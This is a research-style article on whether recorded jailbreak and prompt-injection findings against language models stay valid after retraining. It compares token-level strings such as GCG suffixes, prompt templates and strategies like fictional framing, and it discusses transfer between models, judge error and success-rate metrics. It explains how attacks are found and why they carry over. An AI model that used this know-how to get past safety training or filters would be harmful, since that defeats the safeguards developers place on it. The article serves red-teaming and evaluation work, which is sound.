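# Which descriptions of AI model vulnerabilities stay predictive after retraining

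## Attacks on language models and three ways to describe them

A large language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Companies build chatbots, coding tools and software agents on these models and set rules about what the models may produce. Testers and attackers regularly find inputs that make a model produce text that breaks these rules. When the developer retrains or replaces the model, it is unclear how much of what the testers learned still holds. That depends partly on how they recorded it. A tester can record the exact characters that worked, the whole prompt (the text given to the model), or only the general approach, and these records may go out of date at different times.

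### The model and what surrounds it

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with a number. A single extra space can change where the text is split, and therefore which numbers the model receives.

Developers train a language model in stages, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2025), describes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet. What it learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Further training on sample answers, and on people's comparisons between answers, turns the model into an assistant. Safety training is the part of this further training that teaches the model to refuse certain requests.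 Because safety training changes the weights, copies of the trained model include its effects.

An external filter is a program, separate from the model's weights, that checks the user's message, the model's answer or both, and blocks what it classifies as forbidden. A developer can replace it without retraining the model. Anthropic uses AI systems it calls "classifiers" as filters for its model Claude Fable 5. A filter can also pass a request to a different model. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs much like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. A tester who sends such requests to Fable 5 may actually be studying Opus 4.8.

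In a harmless example, an operator gives an assistant a secret word and tells it never to reveal it. These instructions go in the system prompt, which the application places before the user's message. The security company Lakera runs a public game, Gandalf, in which players try to get a model to reveal a password. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) used the game to compare defences. Some levels relied on the system prompt alone, in a weak or a strong version. Others added an outside check, either a search for telltale strings in the message and the reply or a second call to a language model that looked for malicious behaviour. The researchers later tested the last prompt of each session against the strong system prompt, the string search and the model check. Only 14.5 percent of these prompts failed against all three, so an attack that one defence caught often got past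 another.

The players' prompts date from October and November 2024, and the models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, so the percentage is a historical figure. The layered design is still in use, for example in Fable 5. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025), which uses the same game, describes the attacker's task as getting past both the guards around the model and the model's own training. "The attack failed" is therefore ambiguous unless we know which barrier stopped it.

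### Jailbreaks, injections and red teams

NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the system's own user tries to get round restrictions on its output. In a prompt injection, the attacker exploits the way an application joins untrusted text to trusted instructions. The injection is direct if the untrusted text is the user's own message, as when a player coaxes the secret word out of the model in conversation. It is indirect if the text is in a web page, email or file that the model reads while doing its job, such as a document with a planted instruction that the assistant will summarise. Many of these attacks are possible because instructions and data reach the model through one channel, with no hard boundary between them. Some writers use "prompt injection" only for the indirect kind, so Pfister and colleagues prefer the term "prompt attack".

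A red team looks for such failures in a structured test. Its members may be staff, outside experts or the general public, and programs now do much of the searching. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at Gray Swan AI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, reports the results of a public red-teaming contest held in March and April 2025, the largest up to that time. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents that ran on 22 models, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. A finding is a recorded way of making a model break its rules, together with evidence that it worked.

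The evidence depends on a judge, meaning whoever or whatever decides that an attempt succeeded. In the secret-word game the judge can be a line of code that compares the player's guess with the password. Few rules are that easy to check. The 2025 contest used automated judges for the first verdict and human experts for appeals. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, give the general form. The attacker takes a request *P* that the model would refuse and transforms it into a jailbreak prompt *T(P)*. The model returns a response. The judge then compares that response with the original *P* and answers true or false. The judge works from the original because the transformation may have disguised the request beyond recognition. If *S* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the attack success rate (ASR) over *n* attempts is

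ASR = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ) / n

The measured success rate of attacks depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. In the 2025 contest, 62,000 of 1.8 million submissions succeeded, or about 3.4 percent. The organisers measured the rate per user session and got 12.7 percent. They also measured it per forbidden behaviour and got 100 percent, because attacks drew every behaviour from every model at least once.

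People also disagree about whether a given attack counts as a jailbreak. In June 2026 a hacker announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. People have to settle such a dispute before they can sensibly ask whether the attack still works on the next model.

### One leak, three descriptions

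Suppose that three testers each get the secret word out of the assistant.

The first runs an automated search over sequences of tokens and finds a string that means nothing to a human reader. When the tester attaches this string to the question, the assistant reveals the word. The tester writes down the string, which is a description at the token level because it specifies the exact tokens the model receives. Changing one token makes it a different attack. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes token-level attacks as searches that modify, insert or optimise individual tokens or sequences of them.

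The second tester writes a paragraph in ordinary English, rewords it until it works, and records the final version. Often she can replace the request with a slot and reuse the remaining text for other requests. Pfister and colleagues call the request, or what the attacker wants the model to do, the payload. They call the text that helps to bring it about the trigger. A prompt-level description specifies either a whole prompt or a template with a slot for the request.

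The third tester notes that the assistant withholds the word when asked directly but reveals it when the question comes inside a story. His note describes the attack at the strategy level, meaning that it identifies an approach that many differently worded prompts can carry out. A colleague could use a fairy tale or a film scene, in English or in Italian. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) calls this approach "fictional framing" and puts it in the same family as role play. The researchers refined their taxonomy on conversations from an exercise in which 48 students attacked a small Italian-English model, and one of the nine tasks was to make the model reveal a hidden word.

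Researchers mostly describe attacks at two levels, token and prompt, and the prompt level covers both the paragraph an attacker writes and the idea behind it. Xu and colleagues sort 34 attack methods this way, with eight operating on tokens, 23 on prompts and three on both. They list "strategy-based" in a separate column, as one type of method. This scheme is reasonable for comparing how attackers work, but it is too coarse for predicting what will still work next year, because an idea can keep working in other words after the original paragraph stops working.

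The levels are nested. A strategy such as asking inside a story covers every template that uses a story, and a template covers every string made by filling its slot. Twenty story templates and fifty requests make a thousand strings under that one strategy, even without small edits. Data from the 2025 contest show a similar structure. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* linked successful prompts that scored as very similar on a numerical measure but targeted different forbidden behaviours, and found tight clusters of prompts that shared a template. In a separate map of successful attacks on a single behaviour, the clusters roughly matched broader strategies.

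Because these descriptions are nested, if every way of asking inside a story fails on a new model, all the story templates fail too. But the failure of one string doesn't show that its template fails, let alone that stories in general do. Broad descriptions therefore survive retraining more easily. "Phrase the request differently" would outlast almost any retraining but is too vague to be useful, so a fair measure of durability has to penalize breadth.

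Some attacks don't fit this scheme neatly. A meaningless string found by automated search isn't an instance of any human strategy. The closest equivalent is the search method, and NIST accordingly classifies such attacks under optimisation. Strategies also overlap. Giarrusso and colleagues allowed several technique labels on one conversation, and their fictional framing category matches one category of an earlier taxonomy and partly overlaps with a second. Two careful testers can therefore classify the same prompt under different strategies, even though they would agree on whether two strings are identical.

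### What changes between generations, and what carries over

A generation is a released model whose weights differ from its predecessor's because of new training, though other things usually change too. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 as the successor to Opus 4.6, it also introduced a new tokenizer, which can turn the same text into up to 1.35 times as many tokens. A tester who pastes in a recorded attack string may therefore give the model different tokens and not repeat the original attack. Opus 4.7 also followed instructions more literally, and Anthropic warned that prompts written for earlier models could give unexpected results. The company had experimented with limiting the model's cybersecurity abilities during training, and it added new safeguards around the model that automatically block prohibited or high-risk cybersecurity requests. If an old attack fails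 on Opus 4.7, any of these changes could be the reason, and the tester cannot tell which from the failure alone.

The changes also don't all go in the same direction. Anthropic judged Opus 4.7's safety profile to be similar to Opus 4.6's, but the newer model resisted prompt injection better and was modestly more prone to give overly detailed harm-reduction advice about controlled substances. Some later releases improved more. OpenAI credits new safety training with making GPT-6 Astra, introduced in September 2026, significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol.

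Much still carries over from one model to the next. A new model learns from an enormous amount of text, is trained to follow instructions, and usually receives instructions and data in one stream. NIST observes that techniques for getting round restrictions are often common to different kinds of models. In the 2025 contest, attacks that worked on one model tended to work on related models, such as Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The organisers took this as a sign of shared weaknesses. A weakness here is the supposed cause, in the model or its training, that makes a strategy work. Xu and colleagues warn that previously successful attacks may fail on a newer version in the same family. Both observations can hold if techniques carry over but particular attacks often do not. Testing this requires records that keep the levels of description separate.

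### Written about one model, read with another in use

*Model deprecations*, Anthropic's public retirement schedule, shows roughly how quickly models are withdrawn. Claude Opus 4.1, whose identifier is dated 5 August 2025, went out of service on 5 August 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, followed on 30 November 2026. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to the model fail after the retirement date, and Anthropic acknowledges that researchers' loss of access is one drawback.

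Test conditions also change on models that are still available. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's programming interface no longer accepts a temperature setting, which controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. A tester who recorded a finding at an unusual temperature cannot rerun it at that temperature through this interface.

Developers go back to old findings. OpenAI says that for GPT-5.6 it reproduces reported jailbreaks, mitigates them and tests again. For GPT-6 Astra, it ran regression tests to check that jailbreaks from previous testing periods had not started working again. It also ran new rounds of automated red teaming, which is sensible because a model can resist every prompt in an old collection and still fail when the same approach is reworded.

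An outside reader who opens a year-old report on the secret-word assistant is worse off. The assistant ran on Opus 4.1 then and runs on Opus 5.5 now, and Anthropic's own service no longer offers the old model. The report contains a string, a paragraph and the remark that asking inside a story worked. The reader cannot test any of the three on Opus 4.1, and has to decide which to try first on Opus 5.5 and how much to conclude if it fails.

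## What it means for a finding to last

The reader of the year-old report wants to know which of the three records is most likely to make today's secret-word assistant leak. The share of old attacks that still work is an imperfect measure, because how the tester chose which attacks to record, how many attempts she allows and who judges the answers can each change it as much as retraining does.

### A description as a set of inputs

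We can treat a description *D* as the set *S(D)* of all inputs that fit it. A token-level description fits only a single string, while "placing a request inside a story" fits more prompts than anyone could list.

A strategy describes a set of inputs, so its success rate depends on both the description and who or what chooses inputs from the set. A good storyteller will choose more effective inputs than a program that fills in blanks. A comparison of two models is therefore fair only if the same writer or program attacks both.

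Let ASRₖ(*D*, *M*) be the share of requests for which at least one of *k* inputs from *S(D)* succeeds on model *M*, where *k* is the query budget. A description is durable if success on the old model predicts success on the new one. This can mean that much of the old success remains, or that the attacks that worked best before still work best. Either can be true without the other, so they need separate measures.

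*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens careless use of success rates to a medical study that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Both numbers may be accurate, but the comparison is invalid. Comparing a one-attempt success rate on an old model with a twenty-attempt rate on a new one has the same problem.

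### Retention and the selection effect

Retention measures how much success remains:

retention = ASR of the recorded set on the new model / ASR of the same set when rerun on the old model

Suppose a tester has recorded 100 strings, each of which worked once on the old model. When she reruns them all on both models, 60 work on the old model and 15 work on the new one. Retention is 15/60, or 25 percent, rather than 15 percent, because 40 of the strings fail on rerun even without retraining.

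The old rate falls from 100 to 60 percent because the tester recorded only strings that worked, and some of them worked by luck. In a search that tries 1,000 strings once each, 100 might work 90 percent of the time and the other 900 might work 5 percent of the time. The tester would record about 90 of the reliable strings and 45 of the weak ones. On a rerun with the same model, about 81 of the reliable strings and two of the weak ones would succeed, which is 62 percent of the record. The drop is larger when there are more weak candidates, so it affects automated searches for strings more than a person who sends one paragraph a dozen times while polishing it. Without the rerun, token-level findings would look even less durable than they are.

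Chance affects the result even with plain requests. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Every response was labelled by a judge as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests received more than one label. At temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely next token, 5 to 12 percent still did. Larsen attributes this to small calculation differences on graphics processors and to noise in the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the verdict from many runs 92.5 percent of the time.

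These requests did not include an attack. Within each model, the requests it complied with more often also had less stable verdicts, so successful attacks may be even less stable. Larsen also tested two successive models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B. The newer model refused more often (92.5 percent of responses, compared with 81.3 percent for the older one), but about the same share of requests changed label (27.7 percent, compared with 26.3 percent), so a single replay on the newer model would be no more reliable.

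Small samples add uncertainty. If 60 of 100 strings succeed before retraining and 15 succeed after, a rough 95 percent interval for retention runs from 15 to 41 percent. That calculation treats the strings as independent. If all 100 came from five templates, the uncertainty is much larger.

Calculating retention also requires access to the old model. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that companies often update closed models silently, so the model now available under a given name may not be the one the tester attacked. If the old model is gone, the tester can report only the 15 percent measured on the new one. Sampling error aside, this is a lower limit on retention, because the old model's rate, by which it would be divided, cannot exceed 100 percent.

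Low retention doesn't show that the new model is safe, since defences that passed fixed sets of attacks have failed when attackers adapted to them.

### How extra attempts make a description look durable

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 5 percent, twenty attempts produce at least one success 64 percent of the time, and a hundred do so 99.4 percent of the time.

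Counting a finding as lasting if any attempt succeeds favours broad descriptions, because a tester can write many inputs from a strategy, but an exact string is only one input. If she sends the string once and tries twenty prompts based on the strategy, the strategy will look far more durable even if every attempt had the same 5 percent chance of working.

Retention has the same problem. If retraining cuts *p* from 50 to 5 percent, a developer could truthfully report retention of 10 percent with one attempt per request, 64 percent with twenty or 99.4 percent with a hundred.

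Published comparisons have also given methods different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which a method that varies the model's sampling settings scored 89 percent on Llama 2 13B Chat, and a token-level search scored 31 percent. The first method had 392 responses per request in which to succeed, and the second had one. With 392 responses, a request with a 1 percent chance of success per response would count as broken 98 percent of the time.

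Lift corrects for this by giving the same budget to a search without the description:

liftₖ(*D*, *M*) = ASRₖ(*D*, *M*) − ASRₖ(undirected search, *M*)

The undirected search can repeat the plain request or randomly change its characters. Repetition alone can work surprisingly well. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, at a very high temperature, and 83 percent of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts each, and the best reached 88 percent on this model. That study's baseline was a single attempt at each plain request, which succeeded 31 percent of the time. The best method beat the single attempt by 57 points and the repeated attempts by 5.

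The 5-point figure is approximate. The two studies didn't use identical judges, many of the 160 requests were hardly harmful (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), and Llama 2 dates from 2023. But researchers still need to give both sides of a comparison the same budget, including when they compare expert-guided search with random search.

The table shows how lift changes with the budget when each directed attempt has a 20 percent chance of success and each undirected attempt has a 5 percent chance, again assuming the attempts are independent.

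| Attempts per request | With the description | Undirected search | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 5.0% | 15.0 points |
| 10 | 89.3% | 40.1% | 49.1 points |
| 20 | 98.8% | 64.2% | 34.7 points |
| 100 | 100.0% | 99.4% | 0.6 points |

The description more than doubles the success rate at ten attempts but adds almost nothing at a hundred, because nearly any search succeeds by then. Studies therefore need to report lift at several budgets, including a small one.

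The broadest description is "some prompt will work", for which *S(D)* contains every possible input. Rando and colleagues note that researchers almost always let attackers of language models search this whole space. With a large enough budget, the description could hold for many generations of models, but its lift is zero at every budget because a search that follows it is undirected. "Phrase the request differently" is only slightly better. A strategy-level description is useful if it beats such vague advice at the same budget.

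### When attempts are not independent

The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ assumes that *p* is the same for every request, but in practice it varies. In an extreme case, five requests out of a hundred always succeed and the other 95 never do. The overall success rate is then 5 percent even after a hundred attempts per request, while the formula predicts 99.4 percent. Whenever *p* varies between requests, using its average in the formula overstates what extra attempts achieve.

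Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let *p* vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The expected success rate then becomes

ASRₖ = 1 − B(α, β + *k*) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. For large *k*, the share of requests that remain unbroken shrinks in proportion to *k* to the power −α. A small α means that many requests have almost no chance of success, so additional attempts help slowly. With α = 0.5 and β = 9.5, for example, the average chance is again 5 percent, but twenty attempts break 44 percent of requests and a hundred break 71 percent.

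Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of under two percentage points, while a simpler method was off by about twelve. They also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random edits to the text did worse than another automated method on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. A tester who ranks descriptions by first-attempt results could therefore choose the wrong one for a larger search.

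The Beta distribution doesn't always fit either. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports an attack that succeeded on nearly every attempt for some forbidden behaviours and never, in 100 attempts, for a large share of the others. A Beta distribution cannot assign a group of behaviours a success probability of exactly zero, so the researchers had to add a separate group with zero probability, and the resulting mixture still fitted poorly.

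A tester can make twenty attempts by sending twenty different wordings once each or one wording twenty times. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) treats these separately and finds that success grows at a different rate with each. This affects comparisons between levels of description, because a token-level finding allows only repeated sampling, while a strategy-level finding also allows new wordings. If the model's settings remove all randomness, repeating the same string should add almost nothing. A fair test therefore has to fix both the number of wordings and the number of samples per wording.

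### How the judge changes the comparison

All these measures depend on someone deciding which attempts succeeded. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing automated judging methods on the same 330 responses. The researchers combined 60 harmful questions with 11 jailbreak methods, sent the resulting prompts to GPT-4o mini and removed answers that contained stock refusal phrases. People then labelled a response as a success if the model had understood the question and answered it completely. Agreement with these labels ranged from 29 to 81 percent across the eight methods.

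The problem is larger than these accuracy figures suggest. Only 73 of the 330 responses, or 22 percent, were real successes according to the human labels. One method found none of them and still scored 78 percent, because most responses were failures. The method with the lowest accuracy found 72 of the 73, but it also labeled 233 failures as successes. For the same responses, a study using only the first method would have reported a success rate of 0 percent, and a study using only the second would have reported 92 percent. The sample is deliberately hard because it leaves out easy refusals, so the methods should agree more on an ordinary set. Huang and colleagues' judge reached 97 percent, but on their own data and by the criterion they designed it for.

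A judge with constant errors would do less damage to a comparison of old and new models. But error rates can change with the model. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation

expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

where *a* is the true success rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. In their example, *a* is 50 percent on two models and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both. The measured rates are nevertheless 46 and 60 percent, because the judge makes different kinds of error on each model. If the first model were the old one and the second its successor, measured retention would be 130 percent although nothing had changed. In the opposite order it would be 77 percent.

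False positives can also make a finding seem to last when it has almost stopped working. Suppose a judge counts 76 percent of real successes and 16 percent of failures as successes. If retraining cuts the true success rate from 50 to 2 percent, the measured rate falls from 46 to 17 percent. The tester would then report 37 percent retention, when true retention is 4 percent.

A judge's false positives matter more when an attack makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly accepts 1 percent of failures, independently each time, a worthless description has a 63 percent chance of showing at least one "success" in a hundred attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this kind of inflation in practice, using 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models under several attacks. The judges it tested often fell to nearly chance level when the attack, the attacked model or the type of request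 changed. False positives accounted for a disproportionate share of the apparent success of one attack, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the best response.

People had labelled only responses that another automated judge had already accepted, so "nearly chance" describes performance on disputed cases, but those cases determine whether a reported success is real. The researchers recommend collecting several accepted responses per request and correcting the success rate for the judge's precision, the share of accepted responses that are real successes. To compare model generations, a tester would need to check the precision on each model separately.

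### What predicts transfer between models

In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell and colleagues (2026) looked for properties that predict whether an attack on one model will work on another. They applied 33 types of attack, including role-play templates, persuasive rewritings, ciphers and strings found by automated search, to 313 harmful requests, producing over 10,000 prompts. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters, and sampled ten responses from each model for every prompt, roughly two million in total. An automated judge scored each response from 0 to 1.

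A prompt's strength is the mean of its ten scores, while its success depends on the best one. A prompt that scores 1 once and 0 nine times has a strength of 0.1 and a best score of 1. One that scores 0.4 every time has a higher strength but a lower best score. The difference matters in practice because nearly one in five prompts scored 0 on at least one of their ten responses and 1 on another.

To measure transfer, they ask how well strength on the source model, where the attack is already known to work or fail, predicts success on the target model. Their statistic is the AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick one prompt that succeeded on the target and one that failed, both at random. Then

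AUROC = P(the successful prompt had the higher strength on the source)

with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source has no predictive value, and 1 means that it separates successes from failures perfectly.

AUROC measures how well the old ranking predicts which attacks still work, while retention measures how much success remains. If 60 of 100 recorded attacks work on the old model and only the three strongest work on the new one, AUROC is 1, because the old ranking places the survivors first, but retention is 5 percent. That AUROC is useful to a tester deciding what to try first, but a developer who wants to know how much of the old danger remains needs the retention figure. AUROC also has the budget problem, because success on the target means the best of ten responses.

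Angell and colleagues tested whether the similarity of two models' internal representations, the lists of numbers a model computes while it processes text, predicts transfer. According to a talk by Angell (2026), the team gave each model about 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its representation at the end of each one, from a middle or later layer. For every prompt, they then found the 100 other prompts with the closest representations. Two models count as similar if each prompt has the same neighbours in both. The comparison works even if the models differ in size or use different tokenizers.

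Pairs of models with more similar representations tended to share more attacks. The correlation was loose across all 20 models and tighter among those with at least 14 billion parameters. No highly similar pair had low transfer. Attacks that worked more often on the source model also transferred better, so it's useful to record how often an attack worked, not just that it did. Attacks that gave the model a persona transferred far more often than ciphers. The researchers think this is because natural language draws on representations that models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of one model.

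### The distillation test

A correlation could have another cause, such as shared training data. Angell and colleagues therefore made some models more similar using distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the answers of a "teacher". They trained the student on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, plus about 5,000 of the student's own refusals to help preserve its safeguards. They used no jailbreaks and none of the teacher's answers to harmful requests.

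Each of the three pairs combined a teacher and a student from different model families. In the largest pair, Gemma 2 27B was the teacher and Qwen 2.5 14B was the student, and their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Similarity in the other pairs rose by 0.10 to 0.12. The researchers then selected the prompts that were strong against the student and tried them on the teacher. Transfer increased in all three pairs at every strength threshold they tested, from 0.5 to 0.9. It also increased for new strings that they optimised against the student. Angell described the relative gain for these strings as marginal in the smallest pair and around 50 percent or more in the larger ones.

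This is better evidence than the correlation alone, though it doesn't isolate representations as the cause. Training on 52,000 of the teacher's answers changes what the student writes as well as how it represents text. Similarity also rose early and then levelled off, while transfer didn't follow quite the same curve. The researchers suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer. The sample is also small, with three pairs and one training setup for each. Still, the experiment establishes that teaching a model to imitate another's harmless answers can make attacks carry over between them.

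The same training unexpectedly made one well-known role-play template less effective. The template's average score against the original Qwen 2.5 7B was almost 0.9, but Qwen began to refuse it after training on harmless answers from Llama 3.1 8B, which resists the template. Angell warned against drawing large conclusions because the team saw this with only one template. But it suggests that ordinary retraining can make a prompt-level finding out of date, even without a patch aimed at it.

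The choice of judge also affects these results. Angell and colleagues scored responses with StrongREJECT, one of the eight methods in the *JailMeter* comparison. It had the highest accuracy in that comparison, 81 percent, but found only 26 percent of the attacks that actually succeeded. Huang and colleagues ran most of the methods on GPT-4o mini, so the 26 percent figure may not apply to the version that Angell's team used. If it does, the transfer results are missing many successful attacks.

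### From pairs of models to generations

Angell found that models in the same family were more similar than models from different families. This is encouraging for applying these results to retraining, since a new generation usually belongs to the same family as its predecessor. But a family also includes models of different sizes released together, perhaps with the same training data or with the small one distilled from the large one. The 20 models include some successive versions, such as Llama 3 and 3.1 or Gemma 1 and 1.1, but the chart in Angell's talk marks only whether two models share a family, so it doesn't distinguish successive versions from models released together.

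A listener at the talk raised a more serious objection, that a Llama model would have almost the same representations before and after refusal training but would refuse very different requests. Angell accepted that such counterexamples could exist. He replied that harmless prompts are a weak test of similarity, which makes it more striking that similarity measured on them predicts transfer at all. That is a fair defence of the correlation, but it doesn't help much with retraining. All 20 models had already been through safety training, so the study contains no pair like the listener's. The absence of highly similar pairs with low transfer is therefore weak evidence about a new generation whose main change is stricter refusals.

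*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) gives the objection some support. It compares a base model with the version trained to follow instructions. The two models' representations mostly pointed in similar directions when both processed text that the trained model had not written, but when the trained model processed its own output, its representations no longer matched the base model's in direction. A similarity measure taken only at the end of a user's prompt could therefore miss a change that appears once the model starts to answer, which is when it refuses or complies.

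Whether a finding lasts also depends on how the attack works. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) distinguishes attacks on the input, which different models share, from attacks on one model's internal representations. The internal attacks it tested broke language models but failed to transfer between them. Between models that process both images and text, such attacks did transfer if the two models' internal geometry was sufficiently aligned. All three records of the secret-word leak describe inputs, so someone can at least send them to any model. But a string that an automated search has tuned to one model's weights may still depend on details that the next generation lacks.

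Successive models with the same product name can be similar or sharply different. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024) found that models group mainly by family, with a broad trend by release date. But *PhyloLM* (2024), which compares models by the text they produce, found that the latest GPT-4 versions at the time were very similar to each other and extremely different from earlier ones. Claude 3 was also distinct from Claude 1 and 2. In contrast, the 2025 red-teaming contest found that attacks often carried over between the more recent Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

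Outsiders can't calculate the similarity of closed models' internal representations because they don't have the weights. They can compare outputs if someone saved enough of them before the old model was retired. Otherwise, they have to replay the recorded attacks on the new model, and on the old one too if it is still available.

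## Token-level findings: exact strings

The first tester recorded the secret-word leak as a meaningless string that a program found by testing many candidates on one model. The way the string was found explains most of what happens to it when the model changes.

### How a search finds a string

Most of these strings are suffixes, which the attacker adds after the request. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) introduced the best-known method for finding them, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply with a chosen opening, usually a phrase that agrees to the request, because a model that has started by agreeing tends to go on and answer.

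With minor changes of notation, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, state the goal as

*s*\* = arg max over *s* of log P_θ(*y* | *p* ‖ *s*)

Here *p* is the prompt, *s* is the suffix, *p* ‖ *s* is the prompt followed by the suffix, *y* is the chosen opening, and θ stands for the model's weights. The model produces one token at a time, so the log probability of the opening is a sum over its tokens:

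log P_θ(*y* | *p* ‖ *s*) = Σᵢ log P_θ(*y*ᵢ | *p* ‖ *s*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁)

There are too many possible suffixes to try them all, so GCG improves one suffix step by step. It uses gradients, which estimate how a small change in the input would change the probability, to shortlist replacements for single tokens. It then tests some of them and keeps the best. To find a suffix that works for many requests, GCG adds up the scores for several requests. It can do the same across several models.

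### Why the string depends on one model

The formula measures only how well a suffix works under the weights θ, and retraining changes those weights. A meaningless string may work only because of details in the original weights, whereas a paragraph of ordinary English at least has a meaning that the next model will also learn.

A search can also fit those details too closely. Zou and colleagues found that running GCG for longer sometimes made suffixes transfer less well. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports a similar effect for transfer between requests on one model, Mistral 7B. Suffixes made for one request worked on others 51.3 percent of the time on average, but suffixes that fitted their own request poorly worked on others 71.3 percent of the time. In another test in the same paper, however, a much longer search raised success on other requests from 30 to 36 percent.

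The search chooses tokens, but a tester usually saves and sends text, which the tokenizer may split into different tokens, even on the original model. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) therefore rejected every candidate that changed when converted to text and back. That check covers only one tokenizer, so it doesn't help when a developer introduces a new one, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7. But a new tokenizer doesn't necessarily make a string fail, since some of the 2023 suffixes worked on models that split the same text differently.

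*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) traces how GCG suffixes work inside the model, mostly using the small open model Gemma 2 2B. Chat systems insert a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the reply to mark where the reply begins. The researchers took 1,000 successful GCG attacks and blocked the flow of information from the suffix to these tokens, and the attacks consistently failed. They also copied the model's internal values at these tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, most of which then succeeded. A GCG string therefore depends on how the model processes a few tokens just before it answers, and safety training or a new conversation format can change that processing.

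### Claims of transfer in 2023 and the reply in 2024

The idea that one string could break many models predates today's chatbots. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) called an attack universal if the same text works on any input, and said such attacks often transfer between models.

Zou and colleagues appeared to confirm this for chatbots. They optimised suffixes on Vicuna, an open model, and in one case also on the related Guanaco models. They then tested the suffixes on commercial models with 388 harmful requests. The better of the two suffixes made on Vicuna alone succeeded on 34.3 percent of requests with GPT-3.5 and 34.5 percent with GPT-4, compared with 1.8 and 8.0 percent without a suffix. Neither suffix worked on Claude 2. The paper also reports much higher rates, 86.6 percent for GPT-3.5 and 46.9 percent for GPT-4, but there a request counted as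 broken if any of four suffixes succeeded, so these rates don't measure the durability of a single string.

Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which also gave a reason to expect transfer to GPT-3.5 in particular. Zou and colleagues suggested that this might explain the result, and the distillation experiment by Angell and colleagues later showed that such imitation can make attacks transfer. On some open models, the suffixes weren't needed. Nearly every request succeeded on Pythia 12B with a GCG suffix, but asking the model to begin by agreeing worked about as well.

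In their reply, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade and colleagues (2024) found that optimised strings failed on many of the models they tested. Models trained on people's comparisons between answers were extremely resistant to strings optimised on other models, while models trained only on sample answers were much easier to break. Strings from Llama 2 7B Chat failed on Llama 2 13B Chat, and vice versa, even though the same developer released the two models together. If strings don't transfer between models this closely related, there is little reason to expect them to work on a new generation.

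The models and success rates in both studies are now obsolete, but the disagreement between the studies is still informative because it comes largely from the choice of models. A string looked portable when the target model had weak safety training or was closely linked to the source model.

### A test with agents in 2026

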